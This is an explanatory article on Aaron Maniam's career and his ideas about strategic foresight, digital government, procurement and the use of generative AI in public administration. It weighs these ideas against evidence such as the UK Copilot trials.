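# Aaron Maniam on digital government and AI governance

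## Maniam's career and Singapore's approach to long-term planning

Aaron Maniam is a Singaporean academic and former senior civil servant who works on how governments use technology and plan for the long term. He is Deputy Director of the Institute of Policy Studies, a think tank at the National University of Singapore, and a Professor in Practice at the university's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. His views on AI governance draw interest largely because he has worked in government as well as studied it. He headed the Singapore government's foresight unit and later held a senior post in the ministry in charge of the digital economy.

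Maniam co-chairs the World Economic Forum's council on government technology and the expert group on strategic foresight at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, according to his current National University of Singapore staff profile, *Aaron Shahril Yusoff Maniam*. He is also a member of the OECD's expert group on AI futures. Strategic foresight, the field he comes from, is the organised study of several possible futures to improve present decisions rather than predict a single outcome.

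Maniam joined the Singapore Foreign Service in 2004 and worked at the embassy in Washington from 2006 to 2008. He then moved to the Strategic Policy Office, which did long-range planning for the whole government. In January 2010 he became the first Head of the Centre for Strategic Futures, a think tank inside the Prime Minister's Office, according to the School of International Futures profile *Aaron Maniam*. He left in July 2011 for the Civil Service College, which trains public officers, and stayed there until 2013. After a master's degree at Oxford, he spent three years from September 2014 as a senior director at the Ministry of Trade and Industry. In 2022 he finished an Oxford doctorate comparing three digitally advanced states. He was Deputy Secretary at the Ministry of Communications and Information from January 2020 until mid-2023.

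From 2023 to 2026 he taught at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Many profiles still list him there, including the University of Oxford's *Dr Aaron Maniam* and the Civil Service College's *Aaron Maniam*. He now has a looser affiliation with the school as Associate Faculty.

Some profiles also give him slightly too much credit. FWD50's conference speaker page, *Aaron Maniam*, describes him as "starting" the Centre for Strategic Futures. The government set up the Centre in early 2009, about a year before he became its Head, and officials in the Prime Minister's Office had been working on the idea since December 2008. Most of the method he used there predated that work.

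### Why Singapore took up scenario planning

Scenario planning means building a few contrasting, plausible futures and testing plans against each. The oil company Shell made the method well known, and in the 1980s Peter Ho, then a deputy secretary in Singapore's Ministry of Defence, wrote a paper proposing that the ministry adopt it. According to *Conversations for the Future* (2011), an official history by the Public Service Division, defence came first because military equipment takes so long to buy that the ministry had to look 10 to 15 years ahead, much further than most public agencies. The country's size also mattered. Peter Ong, Head of the Civil Service at the time of publication, wrote in the foreword that Singapore had little capacity to absorb several large policy errors.

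The government began trying scenario planning outside defence in 1991, approved it for general use in 1993, and moved the work to the Prime Minister's Office in 1995. The first national scenarios followed in 1997. The planners had noticed that senior officials watched geopolitics and the economy closely but paid less attention to national identity, so they wrote scenarios to make it hard to ignore. "Hotel Singapore" described a rich, cosmopolitan city whose citizens felt no more attached to it than hotel guests. In "A Home Divided", people identified strongly with their own communities and only weakly with the nation. From 1997, ministries had to review their strategies against the scenarios.

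The scenarios did not anticipate the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the attacks of September 11, 2001 or the SARS epidemic of 2003. Ho, who later became Head of the Civil Service, wrote that these shocks left him uneasy about the method, which he thought relied too heavily on extending present trends in a straight line. It was also slow, as a national exercise took about two years and the team had few chances to update it in that time.

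The government kept the scenarios and added other tools. In 2004 it launched a computer-based system for scanning many sources for weak signals, meaning early and ambiguous signs of change. From 2009, the Centre was responsible for combining the scanning, the scenarios and the government's risk register, and for teaching the rest of the civil service to use them. It ran courses and convened a network of deputy secretaries from every ministry, which met every two months. Its staff were free to work on questions that nobody yet thought urgent. They described their position in the bureaucracy as "tolerated but not embraced", a phrase borrowed from Shell's planners. In 2015 the government moved the Centre into a new Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office, closer to the people who set priorities.

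### How Scenario Planning Plus works

The Centre for Strategic Futures named its enlarged toolkit Scenario Planning Plus. *Our Approach*, its current public description of the toolkit, lists six purposes: defining the problem, scanning, making sense of the findings, developing possible futures, designing strategies, and monitoring.

Planners start by asking what kind of problem they have, using complexity theorist Dave Snowden's Cynefin framework, which sorts situations by how well anyone can trace cause and effect. Building a bridge is complicated, but engineers know how to do it. Reaching net-zero emissions is complex because people, firms and governments keep reacting to one another. The recommended approach to complex problems is to run small experiments and expand the ones that work.

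The next step is the scan. In the version the Public Service Division described in 2011, staff collected possible issues from research, interviews and online conversations with people inside and outside government. Senior officials then voted to rank the issues by likely impact, by likelihood, and by how badly each would catch agencies off guard. Staff kept watching the low-ranked issues, because a low score might reveal a blind spot the officials shared.

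Planners look through the remaining issues for the forces most likely to shape the outcome, and write scenarios around them. One common format is a grid with two important uncertainties as its axes and a different future in each quadrant. The planners then test a policy against each of the four futures, a step they call wind tunnelling, after the way engineers test aircraft.

In a hypothetical example, not drawn from a Singapore exercise, a trade ministry in a small state plans a ten-year scheme to train office clerks to check the work of AI tools. The ministry does not know whether AI's routine office work will still need human checking, or whether local firms will still be able to buy the strongest AI models from abroad.

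| | Firms can buy the strongest models | Foreign governments restrict the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| **AI still needs checking** | Clerks finish the course and find work. The scheme does what the ministry hoped. | Clerks have learned tools that their employers cannot get. The scheme half works. |
| **AI no longer needs checking** | The jobs vanish while clerks are still on the course. The scheme fails. | Clerks keep their jobs for a while, but their firms lose orders to automated rivals abroad. The scheme prepares people for declining employers. |

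The original plan does well in one future out of four. A sturdier version would fund the courses two years at a time, teach on models that anyone can download, and reserve some money for clerks who need a different occupation. The ministry would also monitor signs, such as the number of job advertisements for checkers and any new export rules, to see early which future was becoming more likely.

The ministry did all this without assigning a probability to any of the four futures, which makes the method attractive when nobody has good probabilities. But planners cannot tell from the grid how much to spend on a future that is conceivable but unlikely, and its two axes leave out nearly everything else. The Public Service Division conceded in 2011 that even if planners could identify every driving force, the interactions would produce more outcomes than a few scenarios can describe.

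### Learning by playing

The Centre experimented with games because written scenarios are easy to read and forget. In 2010, while Maniam was its Head, it built a game about labour relations with the Ministry of Manpower. The reasoning came from the military, which repeats wargames under different conditions so that officers get used to surprise.

Maniam took the idea with him to the Civil Service College, where he started CAST, a serious-games laboratory, in 2012. One of its early successes taught procurement rules using mechanics from Monopoly. By 2017 it had produced ten policy games, according to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Conversations for the Future*, a second volume of the official history. The Ministry of Manpower had by then made its own game, in which players looked for jobs or hired staff in three different futures. The game was meant to get officials to reconsider existing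 employment policies.

In 2025, long after Maniam had left the College, the laboratory ran an exercise on AI called "Preposterous Futures". The Centre for Strategic Futures describes it in *Thinking About Tomorrow*, a handbook published in February 2026. The designers gathered five strategic questions about AI from College staff and wrote four deliberately extreme futures, with features such as hyper-personalised learning and AI custodians of public memory. They added fictional characters with conflicting attitudes and built a chatbot for each future, so that the College's managers could ask about daily life there. The Centre says that the exercise helped participants think less incrementally, and that the characters let them raise questions that might not otherwise have come up. It does not report any decision that the College made differently afterwards.

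### The "never normal" claim

Maniam told Quattrucci, in an interview for Apolitical's series on AI in government, that he first explored AI at the Centre in 2010, when AI and technology in general played a crucial role in the futures it studied. AI is less prominent in the public record from that time. In 2011 the Public Service Division gave cyber-terrorism, human augmentation and an energy crisis as examples of emerging issues, but did not list AI. AI was probably one driver of change among many, which is more or less how Maniam describes it.

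In the same interview, he argued that officials learn to aim for a steady state that does not exist. Discontinuous change keeps creating new problems and possibilities, so he describes the environment after a disruption as "never normal" rather than a "new normal". He considers five-year plans and clear blueprints poorly suited to that environment. In his view, governments should keep pace with technology if they can, and otherwise at least be able to respond quickly. He also wants officials to imagine the best and plan for the worst, and he calls governments that fail to plan for the worst irresponsible.

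Maniam spent most of his career in a civil service that already held a view close to "never normal". In 1995, Singapore launched a civil service reform movement whose basic tenet, as the Public Service Division put it, was to accept the need for change as a permanent state.

Taken literally, the claim that conditions are "never normal" is too strong. The Centre for Strategic Futures tells officials that prediction works well enough where patterns hold, such as in electricity demand, passenger flows and the next quarter's procurement. Much of government's work is similarly predictable. The Centre also grants that complex disruptions are not new, but argues that they now interact and accelerate more than they used to. It gives examples, such as the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, but no measurement over time. "Never normal" describes technology policy, where a rule can go out of date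 before it takes effect, more convincingly than it describes government as a whole.

### Does foresight improve decisions?

Singapore's officials have been fairly open about what they failed to foresee. In the foreword to a Centre for Strategic Futures report (2014), Peter Ong recalled that when he was the top civil servant at the Ministry of Trade and Industry around 2005, he and his colleagues often discussed "peak oil", the fear that energy supplies would fall sharply. Within a few years, they were discussing shale gas and cheap energy instead. Ong argued that such disruptions are almost impossible to predict. He concluded that a government should focus on preparing for a range of possible futures more than on sharpening its near-term assessments.

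This answer is fair. The discussions predate the Centre, and a ministry preoccupied with scarcity was arguably not doing scenario planning at all, since a proper set of scenarios would have included a future with plentiful energy. But Ong did not explain what the ministry did because of its fear or what resulted, so nobody can tell how much harm the mistake did, if any.

Officials also apply this reply unevenly, which is a deeper problem. In the second volume of its history, the Centre for Strategic Futures praises a 2010 Trade Ministry study as prescient for identifying the "free agents" who now work in the gig economy. If officials count hits as prescience but dismiss misses because nobody was predicting, no outcome can count against the method.

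In 2011, the Public Service Division proposed a better standard, that good scenarios should produce "better decisions, not better predictions". But its best example of a better decision, Singapore's aggressive response to the H1N1 influenza outbreak, does not support the case for scenarios, because the Division attributed that response to having lived through SARS. As it pointed out, real crises are a harmful way to learn. Scenarios are an attempt to teach the same lessons with less harm, but there still needs to be evidence that they do. The Division itself asked whether Singapore would have done anything differently about the global financial crisis even if its scenarios had identified the risk.

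The Centre for Strategic Futures now says that the impact of foresight is "not always immediate or measurable", and suggests looking instead at whether people share the work, are willing to discuss a wider range of topics, spot changes earlier, or bring more perspectives into their decisions. The last two signs come closer to measuring impact than the first two, which measure whether people enjoyed the exercise, something they can do without changing how they work.

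The simplest form of stronger evidence would be a written record of the policy before and after wind tunnelling, with the reason for each change. It would also include a review some years later of whether the changes were worthwhile, counting the cost of preparing for events that never happened.

Agencies took up foresight at different times, so a researcher could also compare how early and late adopters handled the same shock. The defence and trade ministries had futures units before 2009, while the finance ministry set one up later. The comparison would need care because agencies do not adopt foresight at random. Singapore's food authority, for example, created its scanning unit in 2010 after melamine, an industrial chemical, turned up in milk powder in China. After a scare like this, an agency may well improve for reasons other than foresight.

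An experiment would avoid that problem, and a games laboratory is a good place to run one. Half the policy teams on a training course would work through scenarios, while the other half would spend the same time on ordinary briefing papers. All the teams would then face a simulated crisis that was new to them, and outside judges who did not know how each team had trained would score their decisions. A good score in a simulation does not guarantee good decisions in a ministry. But if the scenario teams did no better even in the simulation, it would be hard to keep arguing that the exercises prepare officials for surprise.

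## What governments need in order to use digital technology well

Maniam divides a government's work with digital technology into three roles. A government is a user when it applies technology in its own offices and services, an enabler when it creates conditions for others to use it, and a regulator when it sets the rules.

Singapore's government has been a user, an enabler and a regulator of digital technology. As a user, it launched the OneService app in 2015 to give residents a simpler way to report problems such as a choked drain or a fallen tree. Residents had often struggled to work out which agency was responsible, according to the Public Service Division's *The Digital Movement*. As an enabler, the government ran SME Go Digital, which offers small and medium-sized firms money and help to adopt digital tools. Maniam's team at the Ministry of Communications and Information worked on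 that scheme, according to the Public Service Division's *We're Learning How to Roll with the Punches and Be More Agile* (2021). The ministry's work as a regulator included protecting personal data while leaving businesses room to innovate.

In his interview with Quattrucci, Maniam said that governments mostly know they have to regulate, even if they do not always do it well. He thinks the more economically competitive countries also understand enabling. He finds governments relatively weak as users of AI.

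This is a practitioner's judgement, and he cited no measurements for it. In the Global Government Forum's *Digital Leaders Study 2023* (2023), a third of the senior digital officials polled at a workshop said it was largely true that their countries had built large, skilled digital workforces, and another third said it was largely untrue. The survey did not compare using technology with regulating it, so it cannot confirm Maniam's ranking. But officials who attend such workshops probably come from governments that take the subject seriously, and many of them still reported a shortage.

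The roles can also conflict. A government that runs its services on one company's products may hesitate to punish that company. Yet a ministry that has never run an AI system has to rely on other people's descriptions when it writes rules for one. Maniam's division helps identify a neglected role, but it doesn't explain what to do when two roles conflict.

### The competent buyer

Governments buy much of their technology from private firms, so Maniam's advice to them as users is mostly about buying. Some staff need to know enough engineering and programming to decide what to outsource and to judge vendors' proposals. Leaders can know less, but they should understand broadly how a technology works, connect it to their organisation's purpose, and manage the changes it brings. Procurement teams need to realise that software, unlike furniture, keeps changing, so a contract can't specify everything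 in advance. He therefore advises against long commitments and recommends relational contracting, in which buyer and vendor keep adjusting the arrangement.

Adjustable contracts are risky for a buyer who knows little. Each adjustment is a new negotiation, and the vendor usually knows better than the buyer what the change will cost and whether anyone needs it. Firms that lost the original bid may reasonably object if the winner's contract grows to include work they never had a chance to bid for. A vendor that might lose the work after a year may also charge more, because it has less time to recover its set-up costs. A ministry without engineers could well be safer with a rigid contract for a simple product than with an adjustable contract for an ambitious one. So governments should probably hire technical staff before they make their contracts more adjustable.

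The best evidence that governments need to be competent buyers of technology comes from Maniam's doctorate, which compared Singapore, New Zealand and Estonia. He found that digital projects went better when the officials dealing with vendors knew enough about the technology, according to the Public Service Division's *Everything We Do is Designing an Experience of Some Kind* (2021). He has said that a project at Estonia's social payments agency and a school payroll system in New Zealand both ran into trouble after governments left vendors to do most of the work alone.

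The finding is plausible, but it comes from three unusually capable digital states. An agency with knowledgeable staff may also have better managers, more money or an easier project, and any of these could explain its success. The cases are good evidence that an agency without knowledgeable staff finds it hard to supervise a vendor, but they cannot show how much a less capable government would gain by hiring such staff.

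### Building skills inside government

Maniam coined "in-skilling" as a contrast to outsourcing. He defined it in an interview, Governance Matters' *In-skilling Our Way to a Digital Government*, as any effort to build capability inside government, which would include training teachers or employing doctors. He gave the interview during the pandemic, when he was still Deputy Secretary. It most likely first appeared in *Governance Matters*, which is the Chandler Institute of Governance's annual magazine, according to the Chandler Foundation's *Chandler Institute of Governance Publishes Governance Matters Magazine*.

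Maniam thinks governments can buy some of their digital tools instead of building them all. An agency that needs a simple chatbot for its website can buy one, because the skills involved are not specific to its work. He suggests that before a project starts, officials ask whether it is critical to their mission, how specific it is to their agency, and how they would measure success. He thinks five or ten specialists may be enough for this.

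That number is plausible for one agency checking a vendor's work, but much less so for a government that also wants to maintain its own payment or identity systems, which need staff on call at night. Maniam has said elsewhere that governments need their own coders, programmers and engineers, but has also warned that simply hiring more technical staff would bloat the payroll. The two positions are compatible if most officials learn to be informed customers and a small core of staff can build systems.

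The three governments Maniam studied found their specialists in different ways. Singapore used scholarships and on-the-job training. New Zealand, which had spent decades adopting private-sector methods, hired from companies. Estonia could redirect engineers whose skills were partly a legacy of Soviet space and scientific research. Maniam concludes that a government should start with its own administrative culture and the skills it already has, perhaps in scientific agencies or the military, rather than copy Singapore's programme.

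Maniam's most practical suggestion for governments with little money is to learn from the projects they outsource by placing their own staff on them. He used a similar rule when he was building up foresight work in Singapore. An agency that wanted help had to supply two people for every one of his, because otherwise it would have depended on his team forever.

Training does not fix pay and working conditions, though. Officials who learn to build software become more attractive to the firms they used to supervise. In *Governments aren't getting enough digital skills*, Peixoto, Kaiser and Rakotomalala suggest that governments could attract talent with hybrid work or with digital units free of some bureaucratic constraints, but warn that governments may need to modernise the civil service more drastically. In-skilling therefore depends partly on personnel rules, which a digital ministry often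 does not control.

### Old systems and very large projects

"Digital government is still government", Maniam told Quattrucci, and most of the obstacles he listed predate computers. Rules change too slowly. Agencies concentrate on what they can supply and neglect what users need. Legacy structures lock officials into existing practices and ways of thinking. Governments also lack talent, and he sees their very large projects as one symptom. He says these are "nearly always destined to fail" because technology overtakes them before even a portion is complete. He prefers modular projects, which officials can change as they learn.

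A hypothetical benefits agency illustrates the advantage of buying a computer system in parts. The agency has 100 million dollars and five years to replace its system. It could order the whole system at the start and switch it on at the end, or order ten parts one after another, each costing 10 million dollars and taking six months. After three years, when the agency has spent 60 million dollars under either plan, a new law changes who qualifies for benefits. If the agency ordered the whole system, nothing is in use yet and it must reopen a design it froze three years earlier. If it ordered parts, six are working and it can redesign the four it has not yet ordered.

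The modular plan has drawbacks that the example leaves out. The ten parts have to exchange data, so somebody has to design the connections and keep control of them for five years. Staff must run the old and new systems side by side. If the new law affects how every part stores a person's income, the agency may have to rebuild the six finished parts too. The agency also has to understand how the parts fit together rather than leave that to a single contractor. An agency that chose a giant project because it lacked skilled staff may struggle with a modular one for the same reason.

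Singapore's experience is consistent with Maniam's advice. In EY's *Start small, act fast and think big to digitally transform government* (2021), Chan Cheow Hoe, a senior official in the country's digital government, recalled that he spent his first year "fixing big projects that were failing" and dealing with cybersecurity problems and dissatisfied users. GovTech, which builds much of the government's technology, later chose to start small and move fast, according to a Singapore Management University article.

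But neither Maniam nor Chan gives a failure rate to support "nearly always". An official who arrives to fix failing projects will naturally remember failures. A fair test would need a list of projects drawn up before anyone knew the results, a fixed definition of failure, and a comparison between large and small projects of similar difficulty. Without that comparison, a high failure rate among large projects might only mean that governments attempt their hardest tasks on a large scale. Maniam's explanation is also more about time than money. If technology overtakes slow projects, a costly system that takes one year should be safer than a cheap one that takes seven. The case for delivering in parts is good even if the failure rate is much lower than he implies.

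### Government as a moral ecology

Maniam believes that how officials picture government also affects how they work. In *From Maps to Metaphors (Part 1)*, an essay that first appeared in a Trade Ministry publication in December 2015, he argued that maps only describe places somebody has already been, so people governing an unfamiliar world need metaphors instead. An official who pictures an organisation as a machine, for example, will focus on its stable and predictable parts and overlook how people adapt.

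Maniam now prefers the image of a "moral ecology", a living system whose members have duties to one another. In *Beyond Control Towers, Vending Machines, Networks and Platforms*, Maniam (2024) presents it as an improvement on two popular images of government. He takes the image of a network from the political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter, and that of a platform on which others can build from the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. He prefers both to older images, such as the control tower that has all the information and directs everyone else. But he objects that the network and platform images are static, assume government dominates, and leave out moral ties.

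The weakest charge against the images of networks and platforms is that they are static. Networks gain and lose members, and platforms are meant to let people do things their owners did not plan. Maniam grants that both can be updated, but wants an image of something that evolves without being replaced. Helen Margetts, who supervised his doctorate, has studied the platform model in practice. *Government as a Platform*, which she wrote with Naumann, associates the British version with experimentation and a "hacking" culture, which does not suggest a static model.

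Dominance is a fairer complaint about platforms, whose owners usually set the rules, than about networks, where no member has to be in charge. Yet Maniam himself once recommended government as a platform, in *From Maps to Metaphors (Part 3)*, by which he meant that businesses and civil society would perform some acts of governance, citizens would help design policies, and governments would share power. He now wants most of these things from an ecology. Margetts and Naumann give him some support, since they found that the British government had struggled with participation. But the platform model already includes participation, so the government had failed to live up to the model.

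Governments do dominate, however. They can tax and imprison people, and no business or charity has comparable powers. Maniam acknowledges this in *Varieties of Engagement in Government Citizen Interactions* (2025), an article for the Civil Service College's journal ETHOS, where he writes that governments have a "highly asymmetric relationship with citizens". Describing everyone as a fellow organism could make that power harder to see.

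Maniam is right that the idea of a network or a platform doesn't imply that its members owe each other anything, but neither does the idea of an ecology. He has to add the word "moral" to "ecology" because, as he points out, lions do no wrong when they eat gazelles, and he could add the same word to "network" just as well.

The ecological metaphor draws attention to the need to end old policies and functions. Gardeners prune, and organisms die to make room for others, but bureaucracies add functions far more readily than they remove them. Maniam recalls a senior Singaporean leader who said that every policy should have a sell-by date. If officials expected policies to expire, they could end one without seeming to criticise the colleagues who wrote it. Maniam had already used a version of the image in *From Maps to Metaphors (Part 2)*, with Singapore's repeated revision of its measures to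 encourage births as his example.

### Who answers for a shared decision

Suppose a city builds a tool to rank applicants for public housing. A charity proposes the criteria, a panel of residents approves them, a company writes the software, and city staff act on the ranking. If a family wrongly loses its place, each of these groups can blame another. The family needs one body that must explain the decision and can reverse it, and ecologies do not contain such a body.

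Maniam's article lists some duties that his ecology depends on. Citizens vote for leaders, codes of conduct bind officials, companies follow at least minimal principles of responsibility, and people increasingly recognise duties to strangers. The means of enforcing these duties differ greatly. Voters can remove a minister and an agency can discipline an official, but a company's principles may be voluntary, and voters cannot remove a charity's leaders. Maniam foresees tension between representative democracy and wider participation, but does not say who should be accountable when a shared decision goes wrong.

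A later talk of his, which the Canada School of Public Service published as *Public Goods of Public Service* (2026), suggests part of an answer. In it, he described the demands on states as layers that accumulate. People first expected security, then efficient use of scarce resources, and now also expect governments to cope with volatility, complexity and diversity. On that view, a government that invites others to shape a decision must still answer for the result. The housing scheme would be acceptable if the city published who decided what and remained legally responsible for every ranking it used.

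### What the image would change

Maniam wants officials to involve citizens and businesses from the start, revise a policy while carrying it out, and explain it at every stage. He also wants more training in complexity science, design and systems thinking, which Singapore already teaches to civil servants it is grooming for leadership. He would extend this training to business and civil society leaders, and start teaching some of the skills in schools. He wrote the chapter "Policy Skills for the 21st Century" for a 2024 World Scientific book honouring Peter Ho, the former Head of the Civil Service.

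Maniam recommends that governments hire historians, philosophers, ecologists and biologists in addition to the engineers, economists and lawyers they still need. He also recommends hiring generalists who can connect several fields, though he accepts that critics may call them shallow.

Most of these reforms do not depend on the metaphor of a moral ecology. A minister can put an expiry date in a law or consult the public early without knowing it. Officials also cannot use it to settle some hiring choices. An agency with ten vacancies and a failing payroll system should probably hire programmers before a philosopher, as Maniam's own account of the competent buyer would suggest. Showing that the metaphor matters would require evidence that officials who learn it make different decisions from officials who learn only the reforms. Maniam offers no such comparison, though he does say that the metaphor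 is an approximation that may itself need updating.

### Technology and existing structures

Maniam argues that new technology will not necessarily make a rigid bureaucracy more flexible. He cites Conway's Law, which holds that organisations design systems that copy their own patterns of communication. He dates the law to the 1970s, but the programmer Melvin Conway published it in 1968. *Conway's Law at Government Scale* (Lewis, 2025) describes how citizens have to keep several logins and fill in the same information on different forms when agencies do not coordinate.

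In his ETHOS article, Maniam extends Conway's law by arguing that technology makes hierarchical organisations more hierarchical, and that decentralised ones adopt it in ways that make them more decentralised. Conway claimed that a design copies the structure of the organisation that produces it, but not that the design then strengthens that structure. Researchers at MIT and Harvard Business School have published evidence for Conway's version under the name "mirroring hypothesis", according to Wikipedia's *Conway's law*. For the stronger version, Maniam can cite the political scientist Amanda Clarke's thesis. He said in his Canadian talk that it found Canada and the United Kingdom were increasingly adopting technology in ways that reinforced their existing structures.

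The OneService app shows that governments have some room to offer services that don't mirror their own structure. Residents see one app, although different agencies still do the work behind it. Reorganising the agencies might change more, but it would not necessarily fix their software. Verraes (2022), in *Conway's Law Doesn't Apply to Rigid Designs*, warns that many organisations restructure their teams to get a better system and are disappointed, because the old system is too inflexible to change with them. A government with decades-old software may have to change its structure and its systems together, a little at a time, which is another reason to prefer modular projects.

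Maniam used to describe technology differently. During the pandemic, he told the sustainability organisation Forum for the Future in an interview that technology "will always be neutral". He gave the example of wheels, which helped to plough fields and also moved cannons, and said that what mattered was how people used them. This view is compatible with Conway's Law as long as the technology is a raw material, such as database software that can serve either a secretive ministry or an open one.

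A finished system is harder to call neutral because, under Conway's Law, a ministry builds its own divisions into its forms, logins and approval steps. The next minister inherits them, and officials who would like to work differently have to work against the software. Since the design already settles many questions about how the system will be used, officials need to decide who will share information and who can approve what before they sign the contract.

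## Generative AI in government work and public consultation

Maniam told Quattrucci in an interview that officials should start by asking which parts of a job generative AI can do responsibly and to a high standard, rather than whether it will replace people. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content in response to instructions. The interview probably dates from 2024, when these systems were much weaker than today's.

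Maniam thought AI was very good at what he called divergent tasks, which draw together a wide range of existing material. One example is finding out what other governments have tried. He also thought it was good at some convergent tasks, which are narrow and specific, such as correcting grammar, adding examples, or making a text shorter or longer. He considered it badly suited to judging, evaluating and prioritising. He argued that officials should give AI as much as possible of the work it does well, and spend the time and energy they save on judgement.

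### Splitting up a policy brief

Suppose a transport minister asks for a two-page brief on whether to make buses free for people over 65. On Maniam's division, the work might go like this:

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Work out what the minister needs to decide | Official |
| Find out what other cities have done and list the options | AI |
| Work out from the ministry's records how many people would qualify and what they pay now | Official |
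| Decide whether the money would do more good elsewhere | Official |
| Cut the draft from ten pages to two and correct the grammar | AI |
| Make the recommendation and answer for it | Official |

Most of this is sensible, but Maniam gives shortening to AI and prioritising to people, and even shortening, the step that looks most clerical, involves prioritising. Cutting ten pages to two means deciding what the minister will never read. If the AI drops a paragraph about pensioners in villages without buses, it has in effect set a priority. The search for what other cities have done has the same problem, because whoever runs it decides which cities count as relevant.

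The official can partly fix this by listing the points that must stay before asking the AI to shorten the text, then checking that they are still there, though this uses up some of the time the AI saved.

### Can AI judge, and should it?

Maniam's reason for leaving judgement to people was roughly that AI may judge badly. A different reason is that accountable people should decide even if AI judges well.

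Recent results count against the claim that AI judges badly. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), an AI system and physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47%. The simulation also assessed what evidence the system asked for and estimated what the tests would cost, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Choosing the next test involves evaluation and setting priorities, tasks Maniam reserved for people.

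Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reported that the physicians were generalists. Hospitals usually pass cases this hard to specialists, so the AI's lead over the best human care is probably smaller. A diagnosis also has a right answer that researchers can check. The transport ministry can check a forecast of how many pensioners will ride the buses, but it can't check whether their mobility matters more than shorter waits for everyone else. The medical result is therefore strong evidence against Maniam's claim when a judgement is about facts, but weak evidence when it is about values.

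Even on questions of fact, decisions need to be consistent as well as accurate on average. A benefits office that treats two nearly identical families differently has wronged one of them, even if most of its decisions are right. Officials can be inconsistent too, so the office would need to test both its staff and the AI system on nearly identical cases before handing such decisions to the system.

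The argument from accountability doesn't depend on AI performing badly, but it needs more defence than Maniam gives it. Suppose a benefits office hears 1,000 appeals a year, of which its officials would decide 800 correctly and an AI system would decide 900 correctly. Keeping the officials in charge would mean 100 more wrong decisions a year, so anyone who favours it has to say what the people appealing get in return. One answer is that they get a person who can explain the decision and who faces consequences for a bad one.

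That answer is only partly convincing, because a minister is already accountable for thousands of decisions that other people make. An official could be accountable for an AI's decisions in much the same way, provided that officials set the criteria, can reverse a result, and have time to examine contested cases properly. So accountability is a good argument for human control of the rules and appeals, but a weaker one for having a person decide every case. Choices between values are different, because voters elect ministers to make them and greater accuracy doesn't give a machine a better claim to do so.

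Human approval also adds little if officials don't have time to disagree. An official who approves 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

### Do officials get their time back?

Maniam's case for delegating to AI depends on officials using the time they save for better work. British departments had a chance to test this assumption in late 2024, when they tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams.

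The largest trial gave Copilot licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations for three months. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users said they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which would come to about 13 working days a year. The average is based on 7,115 survey responses in which users picked a range, such as "none or less than 5 minutes". Analysts used the midpoint of each range and counted the largest savings as 60 minutes. The trial had no comparison group, and the organisers could not establish how people spent the time they saved. Policy teams had trouble using Copilot for nuanced work and for sources with conflicting opinions, which fits Maniam's view of where AI was weak.

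The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) had a better design. It compared 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence, adjusting for job, grade and keenness on AI, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. When the department asked users how much time they saved, 30% said more than an hour a day, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes, and 27% said less than 30. Counting each range at its midpoint and the largest savings as an hour gives an average of about 37 minutes, nearly twice the comparison's estimate. The two figures may not cover the same tasks, but the gap is a reason to distrust trials that rely only on users' own estimates.

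Even the better design relied on staff who volunteered or were nominated by colleagues, did not measure their work before the trial, and used only self-reported outcomes. Among users who saved time, 89% said they put it into other work tasks, and about 60% said they used it to improve the quality of their work or to plan. In interviews, some mentioned strategic planning and project delivery. These answers are the best support in the British trials for Maniam's hope, though "other work tasks" could equally mean routine work such as email.

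The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) addressed a different problem, that AI can create work. The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 30% of them to randomly chosen staff, and asked everyone to keep a diary for a week. The analysts counted time as lost if the user threw away the output or did the task only because Copilot was available. Using Copilot to draft a document still saved 1.3 hours on average. Using it to generate images seemed to save 1.5 hours before this adjustment, but lost half an hour after it.

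The department also watched six people work with Copilot and five work without it. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the results out of five.

| Task | Time with Copilot (min:sec) | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
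| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are far too few for firm conclusions, and differences in skill could explain many of the results in the table. But the results show why time alone is a bad measure, because people with Copilot made slides much faster but the slides were much less accurate.

The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time savings made the department more productive, although it collected little data on the question. Colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. By contrast, about 65% of managers in an Australian government trial saw their teams become more productive, according to *Evaluation findings*, and 40% of the staff surveyed said they had moved time to activities such as strategic planning and mentoring. These findings are also based on impressions, and any managers who had backed the trial may have been inclined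 to see it as a success.

AI has improved a lot since these trials, so their accuracy scores are a poor guide to what it can do now. But even with a better tool, a department still wouldn't know how staff used the time they saved. To find out, it would have to assign AI licences to staff at random and measure, before and after, something the public cares about, such as how long applicants wait or how often tribunals overturn decisions.

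In his talk for the Canada School of Public Service, Maniam sketched four futures for AI, based on whether it transforms existing arrangements or reinforces them, and whether the effects are good or bad. In the good version of reinforcement, the status quo continues but runs faster. The Copilot trials look most like that future, because summaries and emails arrive sooner but the departments and meetings stay the same.

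### Four kinds of engagement

Maniam has also written about what technology can do in public consultation. His 2025 ETHOS article is about deliberation, an organised discussion in which citizens or other affected groups weigh a public question and help shape the decision. He published another version that year in an essay series on democratic legitimacy for AI, according to his University of Oxford profile.

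Political scientists often explain the success of such projects by how organisers structure and support them. Maniam asks why many projects never start, and he examines whether the people involved are willing. Officials may believe citizens have good ideas, or they may fear the cost and the expectations. One politician told him he was "once bitten, twice shy" after participants' demands spiralled. Citizens may be keen, or they may be reluctant because they have sat through a consultation that only rubber-stamped a decision. Willingness is a matter of degree, but Maniam simplifies it into four types.

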